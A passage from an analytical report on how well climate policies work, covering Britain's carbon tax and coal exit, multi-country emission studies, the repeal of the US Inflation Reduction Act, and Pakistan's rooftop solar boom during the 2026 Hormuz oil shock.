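A study by Jan Abrell and colleagues found an effect of 26 million tonnes between 2013 and 2016, much smaller than Leroutier's 100 to 120 million for the same years. Abrell's team looked only at plants that stayed open throughout, and Leroutier's figure for those plants is also small, at about 15 million tonnes, so most of the disagreement is about closures. Across Europe, up to 60% of the plants that had promised to close by the end of 2015 kept running, while most of Britain's shut. That supports Leroutier's view that the tax closed plants that the air-pollution rules had only weakened.

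Even the lower estimate may be somewhat too high. Leroutier did not subtract the effects of the government's 2015 announcement that coal power would end, or of an older subsidy that paid for most of the wind farms built in those years. But even a sizeable correction to 143 million tonnes would leave a large reduction. Other European countries also had gas plants that could have replaced coal, but without the tax they burned much more coal. In this case, the same technology led to very different emissions under different policies.

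### Wind power, falling demand and the deadline

Britain's coal plants generated 143 TWh in 2012 and almost nothing by 2023. *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024) shows that wind and solar output rose by 75 TWh over the same period and electricity demand fell by 16%, or roughly 60 TWh. Those two changes make up nearly all of coal's decline. Gas plants generated about 100 TWh in both years, and Mayo concludes that Britain gave up coal without switching to gas.

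That is true of the start and the end but not of the years in between. Gas output rose from 100 to 143 TWh between 2015 and 2016, while coal's share of electricity fell from 22% to 9%. Gas plants replaced coal quickly because they already existed, and wind farms then gradually replaced the extra gas.

Some of the fall in emissions did not help the climate. Electricity demand fell partly because of LED lighting and more efficient appliances, but also because some heavy industry moved abroad and now emits CO2 there. The Drax power station converted four of its six coal units to burn wood pellets, mostly from North America. Official accounts record no CO2 from burning that wood, although regrowing the trees takes decades.

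From 2014 the government supported new wind farms with contracts for difference, which guarantee a fixed price for electricity. Developers bid for the contracts at auction, and the lowest bids win. A wind farm with a £60 contract receives an extra £15 per MWh when the market price is £45 and pays back £20 when it is £80. Unlike an ordinary feed-in tariff, this protects investors from low prices and consumers from high ones. Auction prices for offshore wind fell from about £115 in 2015 to £40 in 2019, in 2012 money. But wind farms take years to build. Leroutier calculates that projects with these contracts, excluding converted coal units, produced only 1.5 TWh between 2013 and 2017, so they contributed very little while coal was falling fastest.

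The deadline also came late. The energy secretary, Amber Rudd, announced in November 2015 that coal power would end by 2025. Carbon Brief's *Countdown to 2025* notes that the pledge depended on keeping electricity supplies secure. In 2017, before the government confirmed the plan, coal supplied only 7% of electricity. In 2021 ministers brought the date forward to October 2024. The deadline probably did more to stop coal from coming back than to cause its decline. When gas prices soared in 2022, a carbon price of £23 would have been far too low to keep gas cheaper than coal, but by then few coal plants were left to run.

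### Binding later governments

The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed Britain to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. The act also requires governments to set carbon budgets about twelve years in advance, each limiting the country's total emissions over five years. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports on progress. The act was meant to make it harder for a government to promise cuts and leave them to its successors.

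A British parliament can't bind the next one, because any majority can repeal a law. While a law stands, though, ministers who fall behind on its targets have to explain themselves in public and sometimes in court. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. The judges made ministers write better plans but did not order any cuts in emissions.

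The act does seem to have encouraged the carbon tax. The budget for 2013–2017 required emissions to be 236 million tonnes lower than in the previous five years, and ministers feared that EU permits were too cheap to achieve this. Leroutier estimates that the tax delivered 60% to 81% of that cut. Ministers might have introduced it anyway, since it also raised money for the Treasury.

All the main parties supported the Climate Change Act for most of its life. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election, which is due by August 2029 (Ward 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). She argued that the law had raised costs and "did nothing to cut global emissions" (BBC News, *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*). Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced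 the net-zero target, said the decision "upends 17 years of consensus" (E3G, *Pledge to axe UK Climate Change Act backfires*). Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, also campaigns against net zero.

The act still had a comfortable majority behind it in 2026. In June, MPs approved a carbon budget with a new target for 2040. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it (Holder 2026, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*). In September a Conservative MP put forward a motion to repeal the act, but motions of this type rarely lead to a law. Voters are less divided than the parties. Most Reform voters don't necessarily oppose climate action, according to the University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns*.

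Repeal would abolish the carbon budgets and the committee, but it would not bring back coal power. For that, a company would have to build a new plant and believe that no later government would close it. The coal closures may therefore outlast the law that encouraged them.

### Large drops in emissions in 41 countries

Britain is only one country, and an unusually well-prepared one. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) looks for similar successes among about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Most studies start with a policy and look for its effect, but these researchers first looked for sudden drops in emissions and then checked which policies might explain them.

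The researchers modelled emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport in each country, accounting for population, economic growth, weather and the country's existing trend. They then compared each country with others at a similar level of development. A computer program searched every year from 2000 to 2020 for lasting drops in emissions that these factors could not explain, and found 69.

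| Sector | Large drops | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% |

In 63 of the 69 cases, the government had adopted or tightened at least one relevant policy within about two years of the drop. Emissions fell by a total of between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 across these 63 cases. Two of the drops were in British electricity, in 2015 and 2016. The study links them to the combination of the carbon price, air-pollution rules, renewable energy support and the coal deadline, but it can't separate the effects of these policies, which Leroutier tried to do.

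Dividing the 63 drops by the 1,500 policies gives 4%, which understates the share of climate policies that work. About 70% of the drops coincided with two or more policies, so the successes involved well over 100 policies. The method also detects only large effects, of at least 4.5 to 13% depending on the case, and can miss gradual ones entirely. If a building code cuts emissions from heating by 1% a year for ten years, the total cut is almost 10%, but the model may treat the decline as the country's normal trend because there is never a sudden drop. The method also can't capture Germany's role in making solar panels cheaper worldwide, because that lowered emissions in the comparison countries too.

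Some of the 63 policies or combinations matched to drops in emissions probably coincided with them by chance, so the matches are weaker evidence than they appear. The 1,500 policies, spread over 41 countries and four sectors, average about nine per sector in each country, or one every two or three years. If they were scattered at random, the period from two years before a drop to two years after it would contain at least one policy about 84% of the time. The study's match rate was 91%. Policies tend to cluster, which makes chance matches less common than this rough calculation implies. The drops themselves are real changes that economic growth and weather don't explain.

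Subsidies, bans and building codes generally went with larger drops in emissions when governments combined them with other measures. In buildings, emissions fell by an average of 32% when bans and phase-outs were part of a package and 13% when they were used alone. Taxes were the exception and did about as well alone. But in developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in electricity emissions linked to a carbon price. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that supplied the policy data, says this was partly because prices there were too low. Many of these countries also regulate electricity prices or decide centrally which plants run, so a tax may not change which plants are used.

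### What laws achieve on average

In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser used a method that can detect gradual effects. They counted the climate laws of 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and tested whether emissions per unit of GDP fell as countries passed more of them. Each new law was associated with a reduction of 0.78% a year in the first three years and 1.79% a year after that. At the later rate, a country with ten such laws would emit about 17% less than it would without them. Acts of parliament had more effect than government orders, and laws worked better in countries with a strong rule of law.

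Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws were cutting global emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes a year by 2016. Stechemesser and colleagues' total is three to ten times smaller. It seems to count each drop in emissions once, so it is also roughly a yearly figure. The two studies cover different countries and measure different things, but each also has a bias. Stechemesser and colleagues miss small and slow effects. Eskander and Fankhauser may credit laws with cuts that would have happened anyway, because countries already moving away from coal find it easier to pass climate laws. The true effect of climate policy is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

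The evidence on carbon pricing is more consistent. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and markets and found that most had cut emissions, typically by 5 to 21%. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they put the range at 4 to 15%. Leroutier's estimate for Britain is higher, as expected for a country with old coal plants and idle gas plants.

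### How much design matters

Every EU country had agreed to make its power stations pay for the CO2 they emitted, but the price of around £5 a tonne was too low to make gas power cheaper than coal power. Britain added £18 a tonne, and emissions fell by perhaps a fifth. A politician could have claimed credit for a carbon price at either level.

A weak design often reflects weak political will, because a low price may be all that opponents will accept. The effect of design is easier to isolate in Britain's 2023 wind auction. The government wanted offshore wind farms and had a popular, well-tested way of paying for them. But it set the maximum price at £44 per MWh just after steel and borrowing had become more expensive, and no offshore developer bid. It raised the limit to £73 for the next auction, and developers won contracts for about 5 GW. The government's commitment and the turbines had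 hardly changed between the two auctions, so the badly chosen price limit caused the year's delay.

Policy design matters less where people have no cheap and convenient alternative. The governments that ended coal power had the same climate targets for home heating, but gas still heats around 80% of British homes. A power company could replace coal by running a gas plant it already owned, while a household has to buy a heat pump that usually costs thousands of pounds more than a new boiler. Politics is also part of the reason, because voters notice a new boiler rule more than a tax on power stations.

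Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries repeated an average success once in every sector before 2030, they would close 26% of the emissions gap that UNEP had estimated for that year. Matching the largest success in each sector would close 41%. Copying the best-designed past policies would therefore help a great deal, but to close the rest of the gap, governments would also have to use them more often and in sectors where the clean alternative is still expensive.

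## The United States: the Inflation Reduction Act and its reversal

Congress repealed most of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, less than three years after passing it, while Britain's Climate Change Act has stood for eighteen years. Solar panels and batteries worked as well after the repeal as before, so the American case comes close to a test of what clean technology achieves once a government stops supporting it.

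### Tax credits instead of a carbon price

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited national emissions through permits that companies could trade. Democratic leaders in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. Senators from coal and manufacturing states feared higher energy prices. That October Joe Manchin, a Democrat running for the Senate in West Virginia, shot a copy of the bill with a rifle in a campaign advertisement.

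Twelve years later the Democrats held exactly half of the Senate, so they needed Manchin's vote and used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending but not ordinary regulations. A carbon tax would have qualified, but they didn't have the votes for one. The Act charged large oil and gas sites for leaking methane, but nearly all its other climate measures were subsidies.

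A company that built a solar farm could subtract 6% of the cost from its taxes, or 30% if it paid the usual local wages and employed apprentices. It gained another 10 percentage points for using American steel and enough American-made parts, and 10 more for building in an "energy community", a place that had depended on coal, oil or gas. A company that met every condition on a $100 million solar farm could therefore cut its taxes by $50 million. If it owed less than that, it could sell the credit to another company.

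Battery makers received $35 for every kilowatt-hour of cells they made in the United States, almost half of this year's average price for electric car cells. Buyers of qualifying electric cars received up to $7,500. Congress set no overall limit on these credits. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) cites a cost estimate of up to $730 billion over ten years.

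### Subsidies as a way to win support

The Act's supporters also hoped that it would make climate policy harder to undo. A carbon price imposes large costs on a few well-organised polluters, who fight it, and spreads small benefits across everyone else. Subsidies concentrate the benefits on firms and investors, who will lobby to keep them. Meckling and colleagues described this policy feedback and expected the same firms to back stricter rules later, an idea summarised as "carrots buy sticks" in a research passage quoted by E&E News.

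This works only if people notice the benefit, connect it with the law and organise to defend it. Their representatives then have to care more about those people than about the party line.

Companies invested $289 billion in clean energy projects between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, according to the Clean Investment Monitor, and 77% of it went to districts that Republicans held in 2025. The New Republic reports that one White House official was "very hopeful" that this would win support from both parties.

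### How Republicans voted

Before the repeal, many observers thought the strategy had worked. Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans opposed full repeal in a public letter, up from 18 the previous summer, according to ESG Dive. But when a reporter asked Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican who supported the credits, how far he would go to defend them, he said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

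The repeal was part of President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill". The House passed its first version by 215 to 214 in May, and the Senate passed its own by 51 to 50 on 1 July. Axios' *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion* (2025) reports that the House passed the final version by 218 to 214 two days later. The only Republicans to vote against it were Thomas Massie, mainly because of the deficit, and Brian Fitzpatrick, mainly because of cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans. If two more had joined them, the bill would have failed on a 216 to 216 tie, so the Republicans who had signed letters defending the credits had more than enough votes to stop it. According to The New Republic, every signatory of the earlier 18-member letter who was still in Congress voted for the bill.

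That is strong evidence against the idea that local investment alone protects a policy. But the bill also extended expiring tax cuts, so a Republican who defeated it would have let taxes rise for most voters and probably faced a challenger backed by Trump.

The credits' Republican supporters had some success. In June they wrote to the Senate that they were "proud" to have prevented a full repeal (House Republicans 2025). The final law ended support for wind and solar early, but batteries, nuclear and geothermal plants can still qualify if construction starts by the end of 2033. Congress also kept the carbon capture credit and extended the one for biofuels. Oil companies, farmers and nuclear utilities already had Republican allies, which may explain why their credits fared better, though it doesn't explain the treatment of batteries as well.

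### Why so few people defended the Act

Many people who lived near the new projects didn't connect them with the Act. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in 2024. People who lived closer to a project were more likely to have noticed it, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that, overall, 49% held their governor at least partly responsible for such projects and 41% credited Biden.

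Governors could fairly claim some of the credit, because states offered companies land and tax breaks. They also talked about the projects more. In Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian recalls asking a politician in Weirton, West Virginia, who was responsible for the town's new battery factory. The politician laughed and named the governor's dog, which attended ribbon-cuttings.

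Future workers are also hard to organise. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd describe two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, that were expected to create a total of 6,700 jobs. Before the plants opened, most of the people who would fill those jobs lived elsewhere or didn't know they would work there. But people who disliked the Michigan project already lived nearby, and in 2024 they helped vote out three local officials who had supported it. Local leaders wanted money for their own plant but showed little interest in keeping the federal credits, because they believed Ford had invested too much to withdraw. In December 2025 Ford said it would move both plants away from electric car batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

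*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compared counties that received investment because of the Act with similar counties that didn't. The investment did not consistently help or hurt the Democrats in the 2024 elections. That is little political benefit from such a large subsidy, though earlier studies had found that voters punished governments for major climate reforms.

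The Act's subsidies did change some opinions. According to *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026), support for minimum renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points in energy communities relative to other counties, mostly among Republicans. But support for new limits on carbon emissions had not yet changed significantly.

Germany's feed-in tariff created more determined defenders, perhaps because it paid households and farmers directly for power from their own roofs. American credits mostly went through company tax returns. The German tariff also had four years to build support before parliament expanded it, and American clean energy companies may have needed more time. Some of their employees formed a political action committee after the repeal, and most of the Republicans it targeted lost their seats in November 2026, according to Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge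 on clean energy's enemies in Congress*. The committee may have chosen candidates who were already vulnerable, so its effect is unclear.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

*Taking Stock 2025* (King, Kolus and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes made in Trump's first months back in office, and *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) gives the dates of the two main regulatory repeals.

| Date | What changed |
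|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and paused spending under the Act |
| 4 July 2025 | Trump signed the repeal. Wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027 to get credits |
| July 2025 | The Interior Department began sending at least 69 kinds of wind and solar decisions to the secretary's office for final review |
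| August 2025 | The Treasury made it harder for developers to prove that construction had started |
| 30 September 2025 | Electric car credits ended |
| 31 December 2025 | Credits for home energy improvements ended |
| January 2026 | Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect |
| 12 February 2026 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its endangerment finding and repealed greenhouse gas limits for vehicles |
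| 17 September 2026 | The EPA published its repeal of most carbon limits for power plants |

The Interior Department also cancelled all the areas set aside for offshore wind farms and told the developers of two such farms to stop work.

The endangerment finding may be the hardest of these to restore. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. A future president could rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks, as Biden did in 2021, but restoring the finding would require a long rule-making process. If the courts decide that the law doesn't give the EPA the power to limit these emissions, only Congress could restore that power. Environmental and health groups have challenged both repeals, and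 the courts have yet to rule.

### Emissions with and without these policies

Each year the Rhodium Group, a research firm, projects American emissions under current policy. Its ranges depend on fuel prices, economic growth and the cost of clean technology. The first row comes from RTO Insider's *Rhodium* and from King and colleagues. The last row comes from *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026).

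| Projection | Cut from 2005 level by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the reversals | 32–43% | 38–56% | – |
| 2025, after the reversals | 25–29% | 26–35% | 26–41% |
| 2025, if the EPA's rules had stayed | – | – | 35–53% |
| 2026 | 26–29% | – | 27–41% |

Rhodium's projection of US emissions in 2035 rose by 0.8 to 1.2 billion tonnes between its 2024 and 2025 editions. Politics explains only part of the increase, because Rhodium also raised its forecast of electricity demand from data centres. Even with the Act, the United States was going to miss its Paris pledge to cut emissions by 50–52% by 2030.

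The 2040 figures allow a cleaner comparison, and in Rhodium's model politics matters about as much as technology. With the same technology costs, fuel prices and growth, keeping the EPA's rules would have lowered emissions by 600 to 800 million tonnes a year. That estimate leaves out the lost tax credits. With policies held constant, emissions differ by about 1 billion tonnes between Rhodium's most and least favourable assumptions. That range also reflects gas prices and economic growth, so technology alone probably accounts for less.

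The reversals had little effect on emissions in 2025 because most of the policy changes came too late. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimate that emissions rose by 2.4%, mainly because of a cold winter and growing demand from data centres.

UNEP estimated in 2025 that American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the recent progress in its warming projections. New pledges and policies had lowered those projections by only 0.2°C that year, according to Carbon Brief. Part of the loss reflects UNEP no longer counting a pledge that the United States was already going to miss, rather than higher emissions. UNEP's forecast of actual American emissions in 2030 is more informative, and it rose by 1 billion tonnes in a year, mainly because of the policy reversals.

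### What companies built anyway

Developers added a record 50 GW of solar, wind and storage to the American grid in 2025. Kolus and colleagues report that the year was the best yet for storage and the second best for large solar farms, and that new clean power met more than three quarters of the growth in electricity demand. They expect records for both solar and storage in 2026 and 2027.

Texas is building more solar and battery capacity than any other state, although it has no climate target and its leaders oppose federal climate policy. In early 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration reported that developers planned to add about 43 GW of solar and 24 GW of batteries nationwide that year. Roughly 40% of the solar and more than half of the batteries were planned for Texas. Some of these projects will finish late. Most land in Texas is private, so the Interior Department's reviews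 matter less there, and the state's separate grid connects new plants unusually quickly.

But Texas also benefited from earlier policy. In 2005 its legislature started a programme to build power lines from the windy west to the cities, which cost electricity customers about $7 billion. Landowners and business groups now defend the resulting industry. In 2025 the state senate passed several bills to restrict wind and solar power, but the bills died in the lower house after these groups objected. Policy feedback worked better in Texas than in Congress, perhaps because landowners who had received rent from wind farms for years knew what they would lose.

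The national boom is weak evidence that clean energy no longer needs support, because many developers are hurrying to claim the credits before they end. Others are building solar farms because data centres need power quickly and gas turbines are scarce. Kolus and colleagues assume that this shortage doubles the cost of new gas plants until 2030. After that, they project that new renewable capacity will range from 3 GW a year, if gas is cheap and clean technology improves slowly, to 53 GW a year, if gas is expensive and clean technology improves quickly.

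Cheap panels and batteries also have little effect on large parts of the economy. Kolus and colleagues expect zero-emission models to make up only 1% of medium and heavy truck sales in 2040, because they cost much more and no federal rule requires them. Industrial emissions would fall by 4% at best and could rise by 15%. New nuclear plants remain too expensive in every scenario. Even where solar and wind power are competitive, projects wait years for a grid connection, and a growing number of counties restrict them.

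### Do voters want more?

Congress repealed the Act with little sign that voters had asked it to. DeSmith reports that half of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought clean energy projects benefited their communities economically.

Support for climate action is also broad worldwide. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Peter Andre and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would give 1%, and people underestimated the share in every country. This mistake could weaken political will, because people contribute less if they expect others not to, and legislators who share the error will overestimate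 the political risk of a climate law.

In the United States, only about half of respondents said they would give 1% of their income, and saying yes didn't commit them to paying. For a household with an income of $80,000, 1% is $800 a year, and respondents didn't know who would spend it or on what. People may also sincerely want action but vote on other issues.

In Washington State, which usually votes Democratic, support for carbon pricing has depended heavily on the proposal. 59% of voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016, and 57% rejected another in 2018. The legislature created a carbon market anyway in 2021 and spent some of the revenue on visible benefits, such as free public transport for young people. In 2024 opponents blamed the market for expensive petrol and put its repeal to a vote, but 62% of voters chose to keep it.

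## Pakistan's solar boom and the 2026 oil shock

Pakistanis have bought huge numbers of solar panels, mostly to escape high electricity bills, without a carbon price or American-style tax credits. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran et al., 2026), a study from the think tanks Ember and Renewables First, counts 27 GW of small solar systems added in the two years to June 2025, which equals the capacity of all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in the country. Pakistan is probably the best evidence that people will adopt a clean technology quickly once it is cheap, whatever their government thinks about the climate.

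### Why people bought panels

Pakistan gets nearly all its solar panels from China. It imported 2.5 GW in 2021 and 16.6 GW in 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025). *Solar Rush in Pakistan* (Ghauri, 2026) puts imports in the year to June 2025 at 17.9 GW. Total imports had reached 39 GW by March 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Renewables First* (2025). A year later they were nearly 55 GW, so the boom was continuing.

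Nobody knows exactly how many of these panels are in use. For mid-2025, one team estimated 27.5 GW from satellite images, another estimated 33 GW from interviews with 5,300 households and businesses, and Renewables First settled on 38 GW. Jones and colleagues use the highest of the three. If the satellite estimate is right, their figures for solar output are more than a quarter too high.

Grid electricity had become very expensive. In the 2010s Pakistan signed long contracts with new power plants, many of them running on imported coal or gas, and agreed to pay the owners even when the plants stood idle. Then the rupee fell, fuel prices soared in 2022, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made its loans conditional on customers covering more of the cost. Breakthrough Energy reports that electricity bills rose 155% from 2021. Larger customers pay up to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour for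 grid power, compared with about 5 cents for rooftop solar, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*.

Meanwhile, the price of imported panels fell from 35 cents a watt in 2017 to about 8 cents in 2025. At that price, a kilowatt of panels costs $80 and generates roughly 1,460 kilowatt-hours a year, which saves someone paying 18 cents per kilowatt-hour about $260. The inverter, frame and labour cost much more than the panels, but Ghauri finds that small systems with a grid connection pay for themselves in two to four years.

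Unreliable electricity was another reason to buy solar panels. In the early 2010s some Pakistanis went without power for 12 to 18 hours a day. Many who could afford it bought diesel generators or backup batteries, and Jones and colleagues say many of the same people later bought solar panels. Comparing the two periods is close to a test of different technology under similar politics. In both, the grid was failing and the government had little interest in cutting emissions, but in 2012 panels still cost more than a dollar a watt.

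About 7 million of Pakistan's 40 million households now have solar panels. Nearly three quarters of these households are rural, though they are mostly the better-off ones. Factories own about a quarter of the country's solar capacity and farms own about a fifth. Farmers use theirs mainly to pump groundwater. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of irrigation wells with diesel pumps fell from 79% to 28%, while the share with solar pumps rose from almost nothing to 61%.

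### How much the government helped

"The great solar rush is not the result of any government's policy push," Ghauri told the AFP news agency (*Pakistan's quiet solar rush puts pressure on national grid*, Dawn). That is mostly true, but Ghauri's own slides list several ways the government helped. It charged no duty or sales tax on imported panels until 2025. The central bank backed cheap loans for renewable energy from 2016 to 2024. Under net metering, introduced in 2015, each unit of solar power a household sent to the grid cancelled out a unit it took from the grid later.

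The loans and net metering reached only a minority of buyers. The loans paid for about 2 GW, or 5% of the 38 GW that Renewables First estimates. Net-metered systems came to almost 7 GW by June 2026 (Bilal, 2026, *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW*). Most buyers therefore bought panels with no prospect of selling power to the grid. Ghauri estimates that consumers financed 96.6% of the boom themselves.

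Other policies helped by accident. At the IMF's insistence, the government put a levy on the gas that factories burned in their own generators, to push them back onto the grid. Many bought solar panels instead. The levy worked much like a carbon tax for those factories, as did the end of diesel subsidies for farmers.

Bangladesh could buy the same Chinese panels but imported far fewer. It charged import duties of 11% to 58% until its latest budget, but its electricity was also cheaper, so the duties can't explain the whole difference. In Brazil, import taxes and electricity companies that refused to connect new systems were slowing solar power (Carbon Brief, 2025). Cheap panels can spread without much political will, but a government can easily block a boom like Pakistan's, and electricity companies can also get in the way.

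### What the boom did to the grid and to emissions

Grid electricity sales fell from 125 TWh in the year to June 2022 to 111 TWh three years later, according to The News' *Grid electricity sales fall 11pc over three years* (2026). Use of plants burning imported coal fell from 78% of capacity to 11% in two years, by Ghauri's figures. By 2025 Pakistan had more liquefied natural gas (LNG) under contract than it could use, and it asked Qatar to postpone deliveries.

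But most of the new solar power did not replace grid power. Between the years ending in June 2023 and June 2025, the output of small solar systems rose by 36 TWh, while grid generation fell by only about 3 TWh. People ran more fans, air conditioners and water pumps. Some of the solar electricity replaced fuel burned outside the grid, including about 1.9 billion litres of diesel a year on farms. Burning that diesel would have emitted roughly 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

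Ghauri estimates that solar power avoided 35 million tonnes of emissions in the year to June 2025. Solar output that year was 51 TWh, so the estimate works out to 0.69 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about midway between the emissions of a gas plant and a coal plant. Ghauri therefore seems to assume that every unit of solar power replaced fossil power, which overstates the saving. Some of the solar power met new demand, and only part of that demand would have been met by the grid or diesel if people had had no panels. The real saving is hard to estimate but is probably well below 35 million tonnes. Cheap solar power let a poor country use more energy, which is a large benefit to Pakistanis but a smaller one to the climate. It has also made groundwater cheaper to pump, and the number of wells grew by 16% in three years.

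When customers leave the grid, those who remain have to cover its fixed costs. Suppose those costs are 2 trillion Pakistani rupees (PKR) a year. Spread over 125 TWh, they add PKR 16 to each kilowatt-hour, and over 111 TWh they add PKR 18. The higher price gives more people a reason to leave, and those who can't afford panels pay the most.

The government has tried to slow the solar boom. It proposed an 18% tax on imported panels in 2025 and settled on 10%. In February 2026 it replaced net metering with "net billing" for new users, who are paid much less per unit for the power they export than they pay for the power they buy, according to Pakistan Tribune's *Net Billing vs Net Metering in Pakistan* (2026). Daily Pakistan's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reports that Lahore's electricity distributor is now moving its solar users to the new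 system.

Jones and colleagues expect net billing to push people towards batteries rather than back to the grid. A rough calculation supports this. Grid power costs about PKR 40 per kilowatt-hour, and storing a unit in a battery costs about PKR 18. Under net metering, a household could send a unit to the grid at noon and take one back in the evening for free, so a battery was worth buying only for power cuts. If the household now earns PKR 10 for each unit it exports, the same exchange costs PKR 30, and using a battery instead saves PKR 12. Households were buying batteries even before the change. Battery imports rose 220% in 2025, to 4.6 gigawatt-hours, according to TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025*.

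Pakistan's remaining problem is its shared grid, which no household can fix through its own purchases. The World Economic Forum (2024) wrote that modernising the grid would take "strong political will".

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and LNG. The Iran war closed it to most shipping in 2026. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply (about four weeks of world consumption) and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to IEA figures in The Jerusalem Post's *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). The IEA calls the disruption the largest energy shock in history.

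Gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the 2022–23 crisis, and some governments took emergency measures to curb energy use (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, 2026). In June, when the Strait of Hormuz seemed close to reopening, the IEA expected world oil demand to fall by 1.1 million barrels a day in 2026 (World Oil, *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears*, 2026). In August the strait was still shut, and the agency sharply lowered its forecast again.

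Pakistan buys most of its LNG from Qatar, whose tankers must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Only three of the eight cargoes due under its long-term contracts arrived in June 2026, Nukta reports, and power companies burned more furnace oil and diesel. Blackouts returned in the evenings, but solar power largely met demand during the day. Jones and colleagues estimate that solar power had already saved Pakistan more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports by February. The estimate depends on how much fuel people would have burned without panels, but the panels clearly made the shock less severe.

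### Why fossil emissions dipped in 2026

The Global Carbon Project's projected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions is uncertain, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise (Hausfather and Friedlingstein, 2026, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*). The percentages below are the project's own, and the tonnages are rough conversions based on how much CO2 each fuel usually produces.

| Fuel | Projected change in 2026 | Change in CO2, tonnes |
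|---|---|---|
| Oil | −1.9% | −240 million |
| Gas | −0.3% | −20 million |
| Coal | +0.6% | +100 million |

If oil emissions had stayed level, total fossil emissions would have risen by about 0.2%. The war caused only part of the drop in oil use. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, also credit electric vehicles, and oil emissions are falling fastest in China, where more than half of new cars are electric.

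Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. If growing demand would add 300 million tonnes of emissions in a year, for example, clean technology would cancel 200 million of them. It would have to expand 50% faster to stop emissions from rising, and faster still to produce a steady decline.

High gas prices also made coal more attractive. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts a 1% rise in CO2 from electricity in 2026, partly because some countries switched from gas to coal and partly because of the weather. Clean technology is cheapest in electricity, so the forecast is some evidence against the view that low prices alone will bring emissions down.

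Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the Global Carbon Project's study, said that "a reduction driven partly by geopolitical shocks is not a sustainable climate solution". Glen Peters agreed that clean technology is lowering emissions in dozens of countries, but not by enough to ensure that global emissions peak.

### Energy security as a reason to electrify

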